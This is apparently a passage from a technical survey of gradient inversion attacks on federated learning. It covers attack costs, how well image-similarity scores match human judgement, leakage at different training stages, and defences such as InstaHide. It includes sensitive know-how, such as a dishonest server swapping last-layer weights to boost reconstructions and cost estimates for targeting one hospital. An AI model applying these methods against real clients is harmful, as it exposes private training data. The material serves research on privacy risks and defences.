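Seconds are a better common unit than iterations because they include the work inside each step. The CPL notebook reports that 500 counted iterations on one face took 88 and 98 seconds of processor time on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, including plotting the results. That is just under 0.2 seconds per counted iteration, so a typical success at iteration 25 would take about five seconds and a failure at the cap about a minute. These estimates are rough. Iterations are quick once a search has converged, so the early ones probably take longer than average.

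To study how much computation the attack takes, Tabassum and colleagues attacked 100 images from each of two datasets on an untrained network, using L-BFGS with a cap of 300 iterations. Many searches had finished long before the cap, so they tried two rules for stopping sooner. The first ends the search when the gradient distance falls below a threshold. The second ends it when the distance hasn't improved for a set number of iterations, which also catches searches that are stuck. An attacker can use both rules because neither needs the original image.

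Their results for the threshold on CIFAR-10 are a direct test of the value that Wei and colleagues chose:

| Gradient-distance threshold | ASR (SSIM above 0.9) | Mean iterations | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 49 | 235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.55 | 78 | 1,525 |
| 0.00001 | 0.74 | 115 | 3,050 |
| 0.000001 | 0.72 | 180 | 3,764 |

With a threshold of 0.0001, the attack stops too soon for about a quarter of the images that it recovers with a threshold of 0.00001. The best threshold varies between networks, because the distance adds up over all the gradient's entries and grows with their size. A trained network that fits an image well can produce a gradient so small that even a blank guess gives a gradient within 0.0001 of it. With a fixed threshold, a picture that looks nothing like the original can then count as a success.

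Combining both stopping rules gave the best results. The next table compares this combination with Zhu and colleagues' attack and with Zhao and colleagues' version, which reads the label first. The last two columns show the total time divided by the number of recovered images.

| Attack | Digits: ASR | CIFAR-10: ASR | Digits: seconds per success | CIFAR-10: seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
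| Zhu and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.69 | 15.6 | 69.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.72 | 12.9 | 58.4 |
| Combined stopping rules | 0.80 | 0.75 | 3.4 | 39.0 |

Stopping early cuts total time by 73 per cent on digits and 30 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with Zhao and colleagues' version. Tabassum and colleagues also attribute a higher success rate to it, and suggest that running all 300 iterations overfits. But with 100 images, a difference between 0.72 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance. Their runs with the tightest threshold gave 0.71, 0.72 and 0.80, and differed only in how long the search waited before stopping.

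The reported times probably leave out failed attacks, the same flaw as in Wei and colleagues' iteration counts. If the totals cover all 100 images, the four rows of the threshold table work out at 0.05, 0.20, 0.27 and 0.21 seconds per iteration, an implausibly wide spread for the same network and optimiser. If they cover only the successes, the figures are 0.34, 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29, which are much closer together. If all 28 failures of Zhao and colleagues' version on CIFAR-10 ran to the iteration cap at about 0.34 seconds per iteration, the time per recovered image would rise from 58 seconds to nearly 100.

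These images and this network are tiny. Huang and colleagues estimated how long the cosine attack takes on a more realistic network, a ResNet-18 with 32 × 32 images. One attack of 10,000 Adam iterations takes about 0.25 GPU hours (hours on a single graphics card, here an RTX 2080 Ti), and batch size has little effect on the time. They use 0.25 GPU hours as the time needed to recover one image, which assumes that every attack succeeds. But their clients use batches of 128, and they found that reconstructions were already much worse at a batch size of 16 than for single images. Since every attack runs for the full 10,000 iterations, the GPU time per success is 0.25 hours divided by the ASR. If one attack in ten gives a usable picture, that is 2.5 GPU hours.

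Huang and colleagues also estimated the GPU time needed to attack InstaHide, a defence that mixes each private image with several others and flips the signs of random pixels before training. To recover even one image, the attacker must reconstruct the mixed images from many rounds and then work out which ones contain the same original. This takes about 934 GPU hours for a client with 5,000 images and about 4.2 million, or nearly 500 GPU years, for one with 500,000. Almost all of the larger figure comes from the matching step, whose running time grows with the square of the number of mixed images.

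These estimates are for an attacker who wants a single picture, but the same computation recovers the whole dataset. That works out to about 0.2 GPU hours per image for the small client and 8.4 for the large one. InstaHide therefore protects a small dataset much less than the single-picture estimate suggests, at least from someone who wants all of it. The estimates also don't account for better matching algorithms, which would reduce the largest term.

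If a GPU rents for one dollar an hour, one attack on an undefended update at Huang and colleagues' speed costs 25 cents. Attacking every update in a round with 5,000 phones would cost 1,250 dollars, and a typical training run has hundreds or thousands of rounds. Attacking one hospital in each of 1,000 rounds would cost 250 dollars. Computing cost might therefore discourage mass surveillance of a large phone network, but it gives little protection to a chosen target. These figures are the cost of attempts, whether or not the reconstructed images are recognisable.

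## Whether the scores agree with human judgement

A reconstruction breaches someone's privacy if another person can learn something about them by looking at it. Researchers use PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS in place of human judgement because asking people is slow and expensive. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) tested how well these scores agree with human judgement.

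### What people could recognise

Sun and colleagues attacked 14 image classifiers for each of five datasets, mainly with Geiping and colleagues' cosine attack. The classifiers differed in architecture and in protections such as added noise or pruning. Raters labelled 600 reconstructions per classifier for CIFAR-100, 700 for Caltech-101 (photographs of objects), and 100 each for Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes), CelebA (faces) and Stanford Dogs, for a total of 22,400 images. Five people judged each image, and the majority decided its label.

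For the three object datasets, raters picked a class from a list of 20 that included the right one, or answered "none". The image counted as leaked if their answer matched the answer for the original. For faces and dogs, raters saw an original next to a reconstruction, sometimes deliberately mismatched, and said whether both showed the same person or breed.

Sun and colleagues then ranked the 14 classifiers by how much they leaked, once according to the raters and once according to each score. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of classifiers that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. On CIFAR-100, the PSNR ranking put 67 of the 91 pairs in the same order as the raters' ranking and 24 in the opposite order, so $\tau = 43/91 \approx 0.47$.

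| Dataset | PSNR | MSE | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images instead of comparing images one by one. SemSim is Sun and colleagues' own measure. The signs here are set so that a positive value means agreement with the raters.

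The standard scores are only slightly better than guessing. Using PSNR to choose the safer of two CIFAR-100 classifiers gives a different answer from the raters' about a quarter of the time, and using SSIM does so about a third of the time. No standard score is consistently the best. *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) describes LPIPS as the score that agrees best with human perception, but on CelebA it did worse than PSNR. With only 14 classifiers, a gap of 0.1 between two scores could easily be chance.

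PSNR and MSE rank any two individual images the same way, but on Imagenette their agreement with the raters differs by 0.12. The difference must come from averaging, which gives a few excellent reconstructions more weight in PSNR than in MSE.

SemSim is a neural network trained on the ratings. Each training example combines an original $x$, a reconstruction $x^+$ that raters recognised, and one they did not, $x^-$. Training minimises

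$$L = \sum_i \max\{\, d(x_i, x_i^+) - d(x_i, x_i^-) + \alpha,\ 0 \,\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the network's features for two images and $\alpha$ is a margin, set to 1. If the recognisable copy lies at distance 0.5 and the unrecognisable one at 1.2, the loss is 0.3, and training pushes them apart until the gap reaches 1. A low SemSim distance then indicates a leak.

For each row of the table, Sun and colleagues trained SemSim on the other four datasets, so it had not seen the images it was scoring. It still beat the best standard score by 0.11 to 0.20 every time. It also did well on three attacks that were not used in its training, with $\tau$ between 0.73 and 0.75. Sun and colleagues expect it to do worse on images very different from its training data, and medical scans would presumably be among these.

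Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler test, counting how many reconstructions an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier labelled correctly. With a classifier of 82 per cent accuracy, this gave a $\tau$ of 0.70, against 0.71 for SemSim, but with one of 65 per cent accuracy it gave only 0.50. The ratings for objects therefore seem to measure mostly whether the class is visible, so a clear picture of a different laptop from the one in the training image would count as a leak.

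### A score based on edges

Eloul, Silavong and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, had already proposed a score that takes less computation, absolute variation distance (AVD). It compares how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel in the two images, so it responds mainly to edges. In the earlier strip of four pixels, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), brightness rises by 0.2 at each step. The reconstruction that was uniformly too bright has the same steps, so its AVD is 0. The one that merged neighbouring pixels has steps of 0, 0.4 and 0, so its AVD is well above 0, even though both reconstructions have the same MSE.

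Eloul and colleagues designed AVD for sparse images such as handwritten digits, which are mostly black. On these images, a legible digit on a noisy background can have as high an MSE as pure noise. They scale AVD so that random noise is at distance 1 from a black image. Judging by eye, they found that digits start to emerge at an AVD of about 0.6 and that nothing is visible above 0.8. For faces, they found that MSE was also a reasonable measure.

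*Absolute Variation Distance* (Papadopoulos, Satsangi and colleagues, 2023) includes a user survey and reports that AVD follows human perception more closely than MSE, PSNR or SSIM, and about as closely as LPIPS. Matching LPIPS is fairly modest support for AVD, given how LPIPS fared with Sun and colleagues' raters.

### Clear pictures of the wrong bird

People can recognise what a reconstruction shows even when it has almost nothing to do with the client's photograph. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (*CENSOR*, 2025) ran the GGL attack, which searches the latent code of a pretrained GAN, on the gradients of six bird photographs, one at a time. It returned six sharp pictures of birds that looked much like one another and not like the originals. GGL had inferred the label "bird" from the gradient, and the generator had produced a typical bird.

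The attack still exposes the client's private label, which could be the most sensitive part of the record if the classes were diagnoses. But Zhao and colleagues' sign rule recovers the same label from a single-image gradient without a generator, so the generated picture leaks nothing more, even though it appears to.

An attack success rate (ASR) is almost meaningless unless the reader knows what counts as success. Suppose GGL attacks 100 bird photographs and generates a similar, clear bird each time. The ASR is 100 per cent if success means that a person or a classifier sees a bird, but probably zero if it means an SSIM above 0.9. Wei and colleagues' separate success rates for labels and content handle this case well, since GGL would score highly on labels and poorly on content.

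Perceptual scores can also disagree with human judgement. In their comparison on batches of eight ImageNet photographs, Yin and colleagues included DeepInversion, which produces images from the correct labels and the trained network without using the client's gradient. They saw little connection between its pictures and the originals, yet its LPIPS of 0.728 was slightly better than the 0.749 of the cosine attack, which did use the gradient. Their own attack, GradInversion, reached 0.484, which is good evidence that it recovered more than the labels. A label-only baseline like DeepInversion would be useful in any test of an attack that uses a generator.

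Researchers have studied look-alikes most closely in model inversion, a neighbouring field where the attacker has a finished model instead of a client's gradient and tries to generate, for example, a face that the model recognises as a particular person. An attack usually counts as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same private data, also recognises that person. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) gave such a classifier reconstructions that did not show the target person. The classifier identified 89 per cent of them as the target, compared with 0.94 per cent of ordinary photographs of strangers. The attack searches for whatever makes one classifier respond, and similar classifiers tend to respond to the same patterns.

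Ho and colleagues propose judging the reconstructions with a general-purpose AI model instead of the classifier. By that model's judgements, the standard test had consistently high false-positive rates across 27 attack set-ups. Some of these attacks do recover identities. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), human raters judged that 53 to 61 per cent of reconstructions showed the right identity, on two face datasets and Stanford Dogs. But the classifier test's error rates are a reason to distrust a gradient attack's ASR when a classifier determines success.

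### Finding the original in a crowd

A stricter test is whether a reconstruction can be matched to one particular photograph. Yin and colleagues' figure of 28 per cent for batches of 48, mentioned earlier, comes from such a test, which they call image identifiability precision. They measured it on 240 images and judged similarity by a network's features.

ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so a reconstruction that showed only the right class should be matched to its own original by chance about one time in 50. A rate of 28 per cent is far above that. The rate depends on the network that supplies the features and on how many photographs are searched, since an original is easier to find among 100 than among 50,000. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of these attacks, mentions a variant of the test that compares pixels directly, which needs no network and is harder to pass.

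An attacker who already had a collection containing the client's photograph wouldn't need to reconstruct it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker could compute the gradient of every image in the collection and see which one matches the gradient the client shared.

Identifiability doesn't measure how many different people an attack exposes. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) matches each reconstruction to its nearest original and reports coverage, the share of originals that get at least one match. If all six of GGL's birds were closest to the same photograph, coverage would be one in six, even if the match were excellent. Coverage fell for attacks on finished models as the training set grew. One attack's coverage of a face dataset dropped from 100 per cent with 1,000 training images to 38 per cent with 20,000.

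### Training a model on the leaked images

Some attackers may not care who is in the pictures and may only want data to train their own model. In *Leak and Learn* (2024), Zhao, Dabholkar and colleagues ran the cosine attack on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then trained a ResNet-18 on the reconstructions and tested it on real photographs.

| Training data | PSNR | SSIM | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
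| Original images, all in one place | – | – | 94.38% |
| Reconstructions from batches of 4 | 27.88 | 0.907 | 90.34% |
| Reconstructions from batches of 8 | 20.77 | 0.722 | 86.16% |
| Reconstructions from batches of 16 | 15.94 | 0.398 | 76.83% |
| Federated learning with 10 clients | – | – | 72.76% |

Even the poor reconstructions from batches of 16 produced a better model than federated learning did. This was partly because the federated baseline was weak, with data spread unevenly between clients. But on handwritten digits, models trained on reconstructions did slightly worse than the federated one.

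The attack also had ideal conditions, since the network was untrained and the attacker knew every label. With batches of four images, reconstructing the whole dataset would take about 61 days on one A100, a data-centre graphics card.

The lowest-scoring reconstructions were still useful for training. Zhao, Dabholkar and colleagues trained a model only on the batch-of-16 reconstructions with a PSNR below 14, about 40 per cent of the total. It reached 58.29 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 10. Many of these images were unrecognisable, but they had the right labels. When the search mixed two images, they were from the same class, so a reconstruction might contain parts of two different dogs and still carry the label "dog".

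For the same reason, test accuracy is a poor measure of privacy. In an extreme example from Wen and colleagues, a model trained on images vastly different from the private ones still performed well. The 90.34 per cent figure shows that leaked images can have commercial value, but not how many of the people in them an attacker could recognise. However, the PSNR of nearly 28 suggests that many of the images from batches of four were close copies.

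### What the attacker can check

Nearly all of these tests need the original image. *FedPix* (2026), which proposes a way for clients to share less revealing data, states this limitation and uses PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS only from the researcher's perspective. Researchers also need the originals to match each reconstruction to its original, because a search returns the images of a batch in no particular order. *Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* pairs 30 reconstructions with 30 originals in the way that gives the lowest total error. This is reasonable for research, but it gives the attack the most favourable pairing, which an attacker could not work out.

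Training a model is the exception, because an attacker can measure its accuracy on their own labelled pictures. But they can't learn from that accuracy which reconstructions are genuine.

Even a strong attack is less useful if the attacker can't tell which reconstructions are accurate. Suppose an attack returns 100 plausible faces and ten of them are accurate. A researcher would report ten serious privacy breaches, but an attacker who picked one face at random would be wrong nine times out of ten. *No More Guessing* makes the same point about attacks that reliably recover a small share of the data.

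Attackers can look at the pictures and discard obvious failures such as noise. But GGL's birds would pass this check, as would most output from a good generator. The check hardly works for tables of numbers, because a wrong income record looks like a correct one.

They can also run the attack several times and trust whatever stays the same. *No More Guessing* describes a 2023 method for tabular data by Vero and colleagues, which repeats the search 10 to 30 times and accepts the quarter of the values that vary least between runs. This takes a lot of computation, and agreement between runs is weak evidence when the attack uses a generator. GGL drew similar birds even when the originals were different, so repeated runs on one gradient could well produce the same wrong bird.

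Comparing gradients is a better check for a single image, but for a batch, many wrong sets of images can closely match the averaged gradient. The peeling attack and the slicing attack in *No More Guessing* avoid this problem by testing each candidate separately. An attacker knows that any record that passes the test is real, without seeing the originals. Search attacks on ordinary convolutional networks give no such confirmation, so a high ASR in the laboratory can overstate what an attacker would know.

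## Why theory expects early gradients to reveal more

A server can store the updates from every round of training and attack any of them, so it matters which rounds reveal the most. Many researchers expect the first rounds to. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, attribute this to gradient descent, in which the gradients of examples already used in training decay towards zero as training goes on. Hoang, Fuhrman and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling End-to-End Secure Federated Learning in Biomedical Research on Heterogeneous Computing Environments*, give the same explanation and infer that a late gradient may contain little information about the training image. Zhang and colleagues conclude from experiments covered in the next section that the threat lies mostly in the first few passes over the data.

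Wei and colleagues support their explanation by showing attacks after 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 local steps, but nine steps barely train a model, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of training. The attack probably gets harder with more steps because the update adds up several gradients. The explanation therefore rests on reasoning alone. Training usually shrinks gradients, but a smaller gradient reveals less only under certain conditions.

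### How training shrinks the gradient

The last layer's error signals, which reveal the label, also largely determine the size of the gradient. An untrained network with ten classes assigns each class a probability of about 0.1, so the signal is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. Once the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99, that class's signal is −0.01. If the other nine classes share the remaining 0.01 equally, their signals are about 0.0011 each, and all ten signals are 90 times smaller in magnitude than before training.

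Every entry of the gradient is a sum of these ten numbers, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the weights and the image. If the factors stayed the same, the whole gradient would shrink 90-fold. Training also changes the factors, but the gradient still tends to shrink. Wei and colleagues found that the average length of the clients' gradients fell over the rounds of training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

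The size of the gradient depends on how well the model handles a particular image, which the round number only roughly predicts. Wei and colleagues (2020) used a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 86.3 per cent. When such a network misclassifies an image, it gives another class a higher probability than the correct one. The correct class therefore has a probability of at most 0.5, and its error signal is at least 0.5 in size. The network misclassifies about one image in seven, and each of these would still produce more than half the signal of an untrained network.

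Chen and Campbell expect trained models to produce smaller and less varied gradients, but they suggest that an overfitted model, which fits its training images much better than new ones, may be an exception on unseen images. Unseen images are the most likely to cause such exceptions, and in a large phone network most images are new to the model, because a phone usually takes part in only one round.

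### Length and direction

Suppose one of the values entering the last layer is 0.7. The weight gradient for the correct class is the error signal times 0.7, and the bias gradient is the error signal, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the 0.7. Suppose the client then adds noise of typical size 0.01, which happens to raise the weight gradient by 0.01 and lower the bias gradient by 0.01.

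| | Untrained network | Network 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gradient | −0.63 | −0.007 |
| Bias gradient | −0.9 | −0.01 |
| Recovered value, no noise | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Recovered value, with noise | 0.68 | −0.15 |

The noise hardly matters at the start and ruins the result later. Without noise, the shrinkage costs the attacker nothing.

The cosine attack by Geiping and colleagues compares only the directions of gradients, so a 90-fold shrinkage doesn't affect it at all. They trust the direction because the angle between two images' gradients shows how much a training step on one image would change the network's prediction for the other. Their search therefore looks for an image that would change the model in the same way as the private one. An attack based on squared distance can also ignore the shrinkage by first scaling both gradients to length 1, because

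$$\left\lVert \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert} - \frac{g^*}{\lVert g^*\rVert} \right\rVert^2 = 2\left(1 - \frac{g\cdot g^*}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g^*\rVert}\right).$$

If all gradients shrink 90-fold, squared distances between them shrink 8,100-fold. Unless the attacker rescales, an optimiser with fixed settings may then stop early because the objective looks flat.

Rounding can also distort small gradients, especially when clients send weights. Computers usually store a weight near 0.5 in steps of about 0.00000006. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient entry of 0.000001 changes the weight by 0.0000001, and rounding can distort that change by up to 30 per cent. If the entry were 90 times larger, rounding would distort the change by at most about 0.3 per cent.

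Shrinkage also affects how much noise a client should add. In 2023 and 2024, Wei and colleagues recommended noise that decreases as the gradients do, since constant noise can reduce the model's accuracy late in training. But if the noise in the example also fell 90-fold, the attacker would recover 0.68 at both stages. Reducing the noise this much is safe only if late gradients reveal less for some reason other than their size.

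### What else changes as the network learns

Small gradients probably don't fully explain why trained networks leak less, since the cosine attack ignores gradient length and still does worse on them, as the next section shows. *Beyond Gradients* (2022) attributes failures on trained models to small gradients and presents an attack with extra terms that don't depend on gradient length. These terms improve the images, but the attack still recovers far fewer than it does from untrained models, so the direction of the gradient must also become less useful.

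In the extreme case, a network fits several images so well that all their gradients are zero, and an attacker cannot use the gradients to tell the images apart. Zero gradients are rare in practice. Geiping and colleagues attribute this partly to the finite length of training and the random alteration of training images.

Guo and colleagues propose a more general rule, that recovery is harder under one set of weights than another if, for every distance, more images have gradients within that distance of the private image's gradient. They argue that a well-trained model makes gradients more alike in this way, and that a batch with many repeated labels has a similar effect. The rule depends heavily on the choice of distance. With squared distance, dividing every gradient by 90 brings the gradients closer together, so the rule predicts a harder attack even though the attacker can undo the change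 by multiplying by 90. The rule is a good explanation only with a distance that ignores the gradients' length, such as one based on the cosine.

The last layer shows how directions can become more alike. Let $e$ be an image's list of error signals and $h$ its features, the values that enter the last layer. The weight gradient $G$ is the table of all products of an entry of $e$ and an entry of $h$, so for two images

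$$\cos(G_1, G_2) = \cos(e_1, e_2)\,\cos(h_1, h_2).$$

Training for classification tends to pull together the features of images in the same class. If the cosine similarity between the features of two cat photos rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and their error signals point the same way, the cosine similarity between their last-layer gradients also rises to 0.95. This makes it harder for the attacker to tell the two photos apart.

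Earlier layers can lose detail too, and the class-typical colours and misplaced animals in the ImageNet reconstructions by Geiping and colleagues are signs of this. They attribute the misplaced animals to data augmentation, the random alteration of training images. A test with two network designs makes this plausible. They recovered an image well from an ordinary convolutional network, but an object's position was impossible to recover from a network that responds identically wherever the object appears.

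However, better features can also leak more. Yin and colleagues attacked three networks trained on ImageNet. Reconstructions from a ResNet-50 that had learned its features without labels were the best, with a PSNR of 12.9, compared with 11.8 for a ResNet-50 with standard training and 10.7 for the smaller ResNet-18. Learning without labels may preserve more of what makes each photograph different, since training doesn't sort the photographs into classes. The comparison is evidence against the idea that learning only hides detail, but it doesn't show how leakage changes during training, because all three networks were already trained.

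Training also changes which neurons fire. This affects attacks such as SPEAR, which needs groups of neurons that are all silent for one image. With random weights, each neuron is silent for about half the images, and the chance of picking such a group is about one in 26,000 for a batch of 20. If training left each neuron silent for 70 per cent of images, the chance would rise to about one in 44. At 30 per cent, it would fall to one in 430 million. These figures are exact only for neurons that fire independently, which trained neurons do not, but they show that training could help or hinder such an attack. If almost every neuron falls silent, the gradient contains too few measurements for any attack to separate the images.

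### A proof for random weights

Wang, Lee and Lei (2022) proved in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* that a single gradient from an untrained network can be enough to recover a whole batch. They were responding to the view that a network leaks little until it has memorised its training data.

Their basic network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Neuron $j$ has random weights $w_j$, drawn from a normal distribution, and the output is the average of the neurons' activations. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the label. Leaving out constant factors, the gradient entry for neuron $j$'s output weight is

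$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x_i),$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\sigma$ the activation function and $r_i$ the residual, which is the network's output for image $x_i$ minus its label.

Each neuron gives the attacker the value of the same unknown function at a different random point $w_j$. Because the attacker knows these points and their distribution, a standard result called Stein's lemma lets them estimate the function's average derivatives from its values. The average third derivative is proportional to

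$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i\; x_i \otimes x_i \otimes x_i ,$$

a three-dimensional table in which each entry adds up products of three pixel values from the same image. If the images are linearly independent, such a table splits into separate images in only one way. A table of products of two pixels isn't enough, because many different batches produce the same one. The method therefore fails with a quadratic activation function, which reveals only the table of pairs, and with a linear one, which reveals only a weighted sum of the images.

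The full theorem has several conditions:

- The images are linearly independent. Wang and colleagues also scale them to the same length, mainly to simplify the proof.
- The batch is no larger than roughly the fourth root of the number of input values. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 7 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 20 of 224 × 224.
- The number of neurons grows at least in proportion to the number of input values $d$. The error then falls roughly as $\sqrt{d/m}$, so four times as many neurons halve it.
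- The activation function has a non-zero average third or fourth derivative, as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh do.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to deeper fully connected networks. A malicious server can set the early layers to pass the image through unchanged, and a passive attacker can work back through random layers if they are invertible. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks. The main experiments are also small, with two artificial inputs and a network 5,000 neurons wide.

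The proof shows that leakage can be severe before training, but it doesn't show that later rounds are safer. Training replaces the random weights with ones whose distribution the attacker can't write down, so this method stops working, though another might still work.

If every residual falls 90-fold, the whole table $T$ shrinks, but the attacker can still split it into the same images. If the network fits one image much better than the rest, that image's part of the table becomes much smaller than the others. The error grows with the ratio of the largest residual to the smallest. Wang and colleagues note that adding a large constant to the network's output would make the residuals similar again, though a server that did this would be an active attacker. They also argue that constant noise has little effect because the attacker averages over many neurons. Their argument assumes residuals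 of ordinary size. If the residuals were 90 times smaller, the same noise would have 90 times the effect.

### Hard examples late in training

Uneven errors could also make late gradients more revealing for some images. Suppose a batch contains 32 cat photos. In an untrained network, each has an error signal of about −0.9 for the cat class, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the plain average of their features. Later, the network is 99 per cent sure about 31 of them but gives the last one, a hairless cat, a probability of only 0.1. The total error signal is now $-(0.9 + 31 \times 0.01) = -1.21$, so the division gives a weighted average, with $0.9/1.21$, or 74 per cent, of the weight on the hairless cat's features and 26 per cent on the average of the others.

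Averaging over a batch protects an unusual image much less once the network has learned the usual ones. The images it still fits poorly are likely to be atypical or wrongly labelled, so the risk would fall on particular people even if the average image became safer. An average PSNR over the batch could hide this completely.

The best evidence for this argument comes from a test by Yin and colleagues. They had noticed that images with larger gradients were generally easier to reconstruct, so they built batches from the photograph with the largest gradient in each ImageNet class. Using these batches nearly doubled the share of reconstructions matched to the right original.

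This supports the idea that hard images leak more, but it doesn't test whether one hard image stands out among easy ones, because every image in the special batches had a long gradient. The matching test may also favour unusual photographs, since a strange-looking cat is easier to find among other cats than a typical one, even if both reconstructions are equally good. A more direct test would put one hard image into batches of easy ones and compare its reconstructions at several stages of training.

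### Gradients that match because they are small

Small gradients can also distort the measurements. In their 2020 framework, Wei and colleagues count a guess as a match when the squared distance between its gradient and the client's falls below a fixed threshold of 0.0001. Once the squared length of the client's gradient is below that threshold, even a blank guess can count as a match if its own gradient is close to zero.

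For the last layer alone, the gradient's squared length is the sum of the squared error signals times $1 + \lVert h \rVert^2$, where $h$ is the layer's input and the 1 comes from the biases. Suppose $\lVert h \rVert^2 = 10$ and there are ten classes, with the wrong classes equally sharing the probability not assigned to the correct one.

| Probability of the correct class | Squared gradient length, last layer | Does a guess with no gradient count as a match? |
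|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | No |
| 99% | 0.0012 | No |
| 99.8% | 0.00005 | Yes |

The other layers add to the length, so a real network would have to be somewhat more confident than this. If Wei and colleagues applied the threshold to the unsquared distance, the last layer alone would require a probability of about 99.997 per cent.

A guessed image produces almost no gradient if the network confidently gives it the correct label. If the training image shows a cat, the guess could be a photograph of a different cat or a meaningless pattern that the network classifies as a cat. The CPL attack by Wei and colleagues makes such guesses more likely because it penalises any guess that the network doesn't assign to the correct label. The search can also stop after very few iterations, so the attack appears to succeed with little computation.

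Their published results probably avoid this problem, since they seem to come from untrained networks. But if the same rule is used to compare training stages, the attack success rate could rise as the network fits its data better, even while the reconstructions get worse. Dividing the squared distance by the squared length of the client's gradient fixes this, because a guess whose gradient is zero then scores 1 at every stage. An attacker can compute this ratio without the original image.

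## Experiments at different stages of training

In 2019 Zhu and colleagues wrote that an attacker could use their method at any time during training, but every network they attacked had random weights. Researchers have since attacked trained and partly trained networks, and most found that reconstructions get worse as training goes on. How much worse depends greatly on the network and the attack, and in one test on chest X-rays the reconstructions got better.

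### The same network before and after training

Geiping and colleagues attacked the first 100 images of the CIFAR-10 validation set one at a time. They used two networks, both with random weights and after training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the PSNR.

| Network | Attack | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, smooth network | Squared distance, L-BFGS | 46.25 ± 12.66 | 13.24 ± 5.44 |
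| Small, smooth network | Cosine attack | 18.00 ± 3.33 | 18.08 ± 4.27 |
| ResNet | Squared distance, L-BFGS | 10.29 ± 5.38 | 6.90 ± 2.80 |
| ResNet | Cosine attack | 19.83 ± 2.96 | 13.95 ± 3.38 |

On the small network, training lowers the older attack's PSNR by 33 dB from 46, which makes its mean squared error about 2,000 times as large. The cosine attack scores 18 both before and after training. Much of the older attack's drop is therefore due to its own weakness, since the trained network's gradients still allow a PSNR of 18. Training does set the attacker back, however, because the best score from either attack falls from 46 to 18. The older attack alone would suggest that training nearly stops the leak, while the cosine attack alone would suggest that training makes no difference, because it misses most of what the untrained network's gradients reveal.

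The cosine attack's PSNR was 5.9 dB lower on the trained ResNet than on the untrained one, so its mean squared error roughly quadrupled. With 100 images, this drop is too large to be chance. But Geiping and colleagues thought the reconstructions from the trained ResNet looked better. PSNR penalises an object in the wrong place, and they found that trained networks tend to lose an object's position, which may explain part of the disagreement. The choice of network matters about as much as training does, since the trained ResNet-18 in their test of the attack's components scored about the same as the untrained ResNet in the table.

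They also describe how a dishonest server can undo some of the effect of training by swapping two rows of weights in the network's last layer, along with the matching biases. Suppose the trained network gave the correct class, "cat", a probability of 99 per cent and "dog" 0.1 per cent. After the swap it gives "cat" 0.1 per cent, so the error signal for "cat" goes from −0.01 to −0.999. Reconstructions from these gradients scored higher, and a client would have trouble noticing the swap. Any protection from training therefore depends partly on the server's honesty.

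A passive attacker can also use a few pictures of its own from the same class as the image it is trying to reconstruct. *Beyond Gradients* describes a search with two extra terms, which pull the guess's activations, and the correlations between them, towards those of the attacker's pictures. The search was tested on ResNet-9 networks trained to 87.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.3 per cent on children's chest X-rays. Over 32 images, the extra terms raised the mean PSNR from 11.2 to 12.5 dB on CIFAR-10 and from 15.7 to 16.7 dB on the X-rays. They had added 1.8 and 2.2 dB in the main ResNet-9 tests, which seem to have used untrained weights. The extra terms thus helped less against trained networks, where many reconstructions were still noise.

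### Three broken defences

A comparison of untrained and fully trained networks doesn't show when the change happens. Balunović and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images throughout the early part of training, against three defences that had withstood earlier attacks:

- ATS (Automatic Transformation Search) distorts each image before training with a sequence of three to six alterations. Its designers chose the sequences partly by how well a trained network then resisted reconstruction.
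- Soteria changes the gradient of one fully connected layer, so that an image reconstructed from it looks very different from the original.
- PRECODE inserts a module near the end of the network that adds randomness to the features passing through it.

Balunović and colleagues ran the cosine attack against ATS on single images during the first 1,000 steps of training. The reconstructions were excellent at first but began to get worse after about 10 steps, and by step 50 the attack no longer recovered the images reliably. Training used batches of 32, so 50 steps cover 1,600 images, about 3 per cent of the 50,000 training images.

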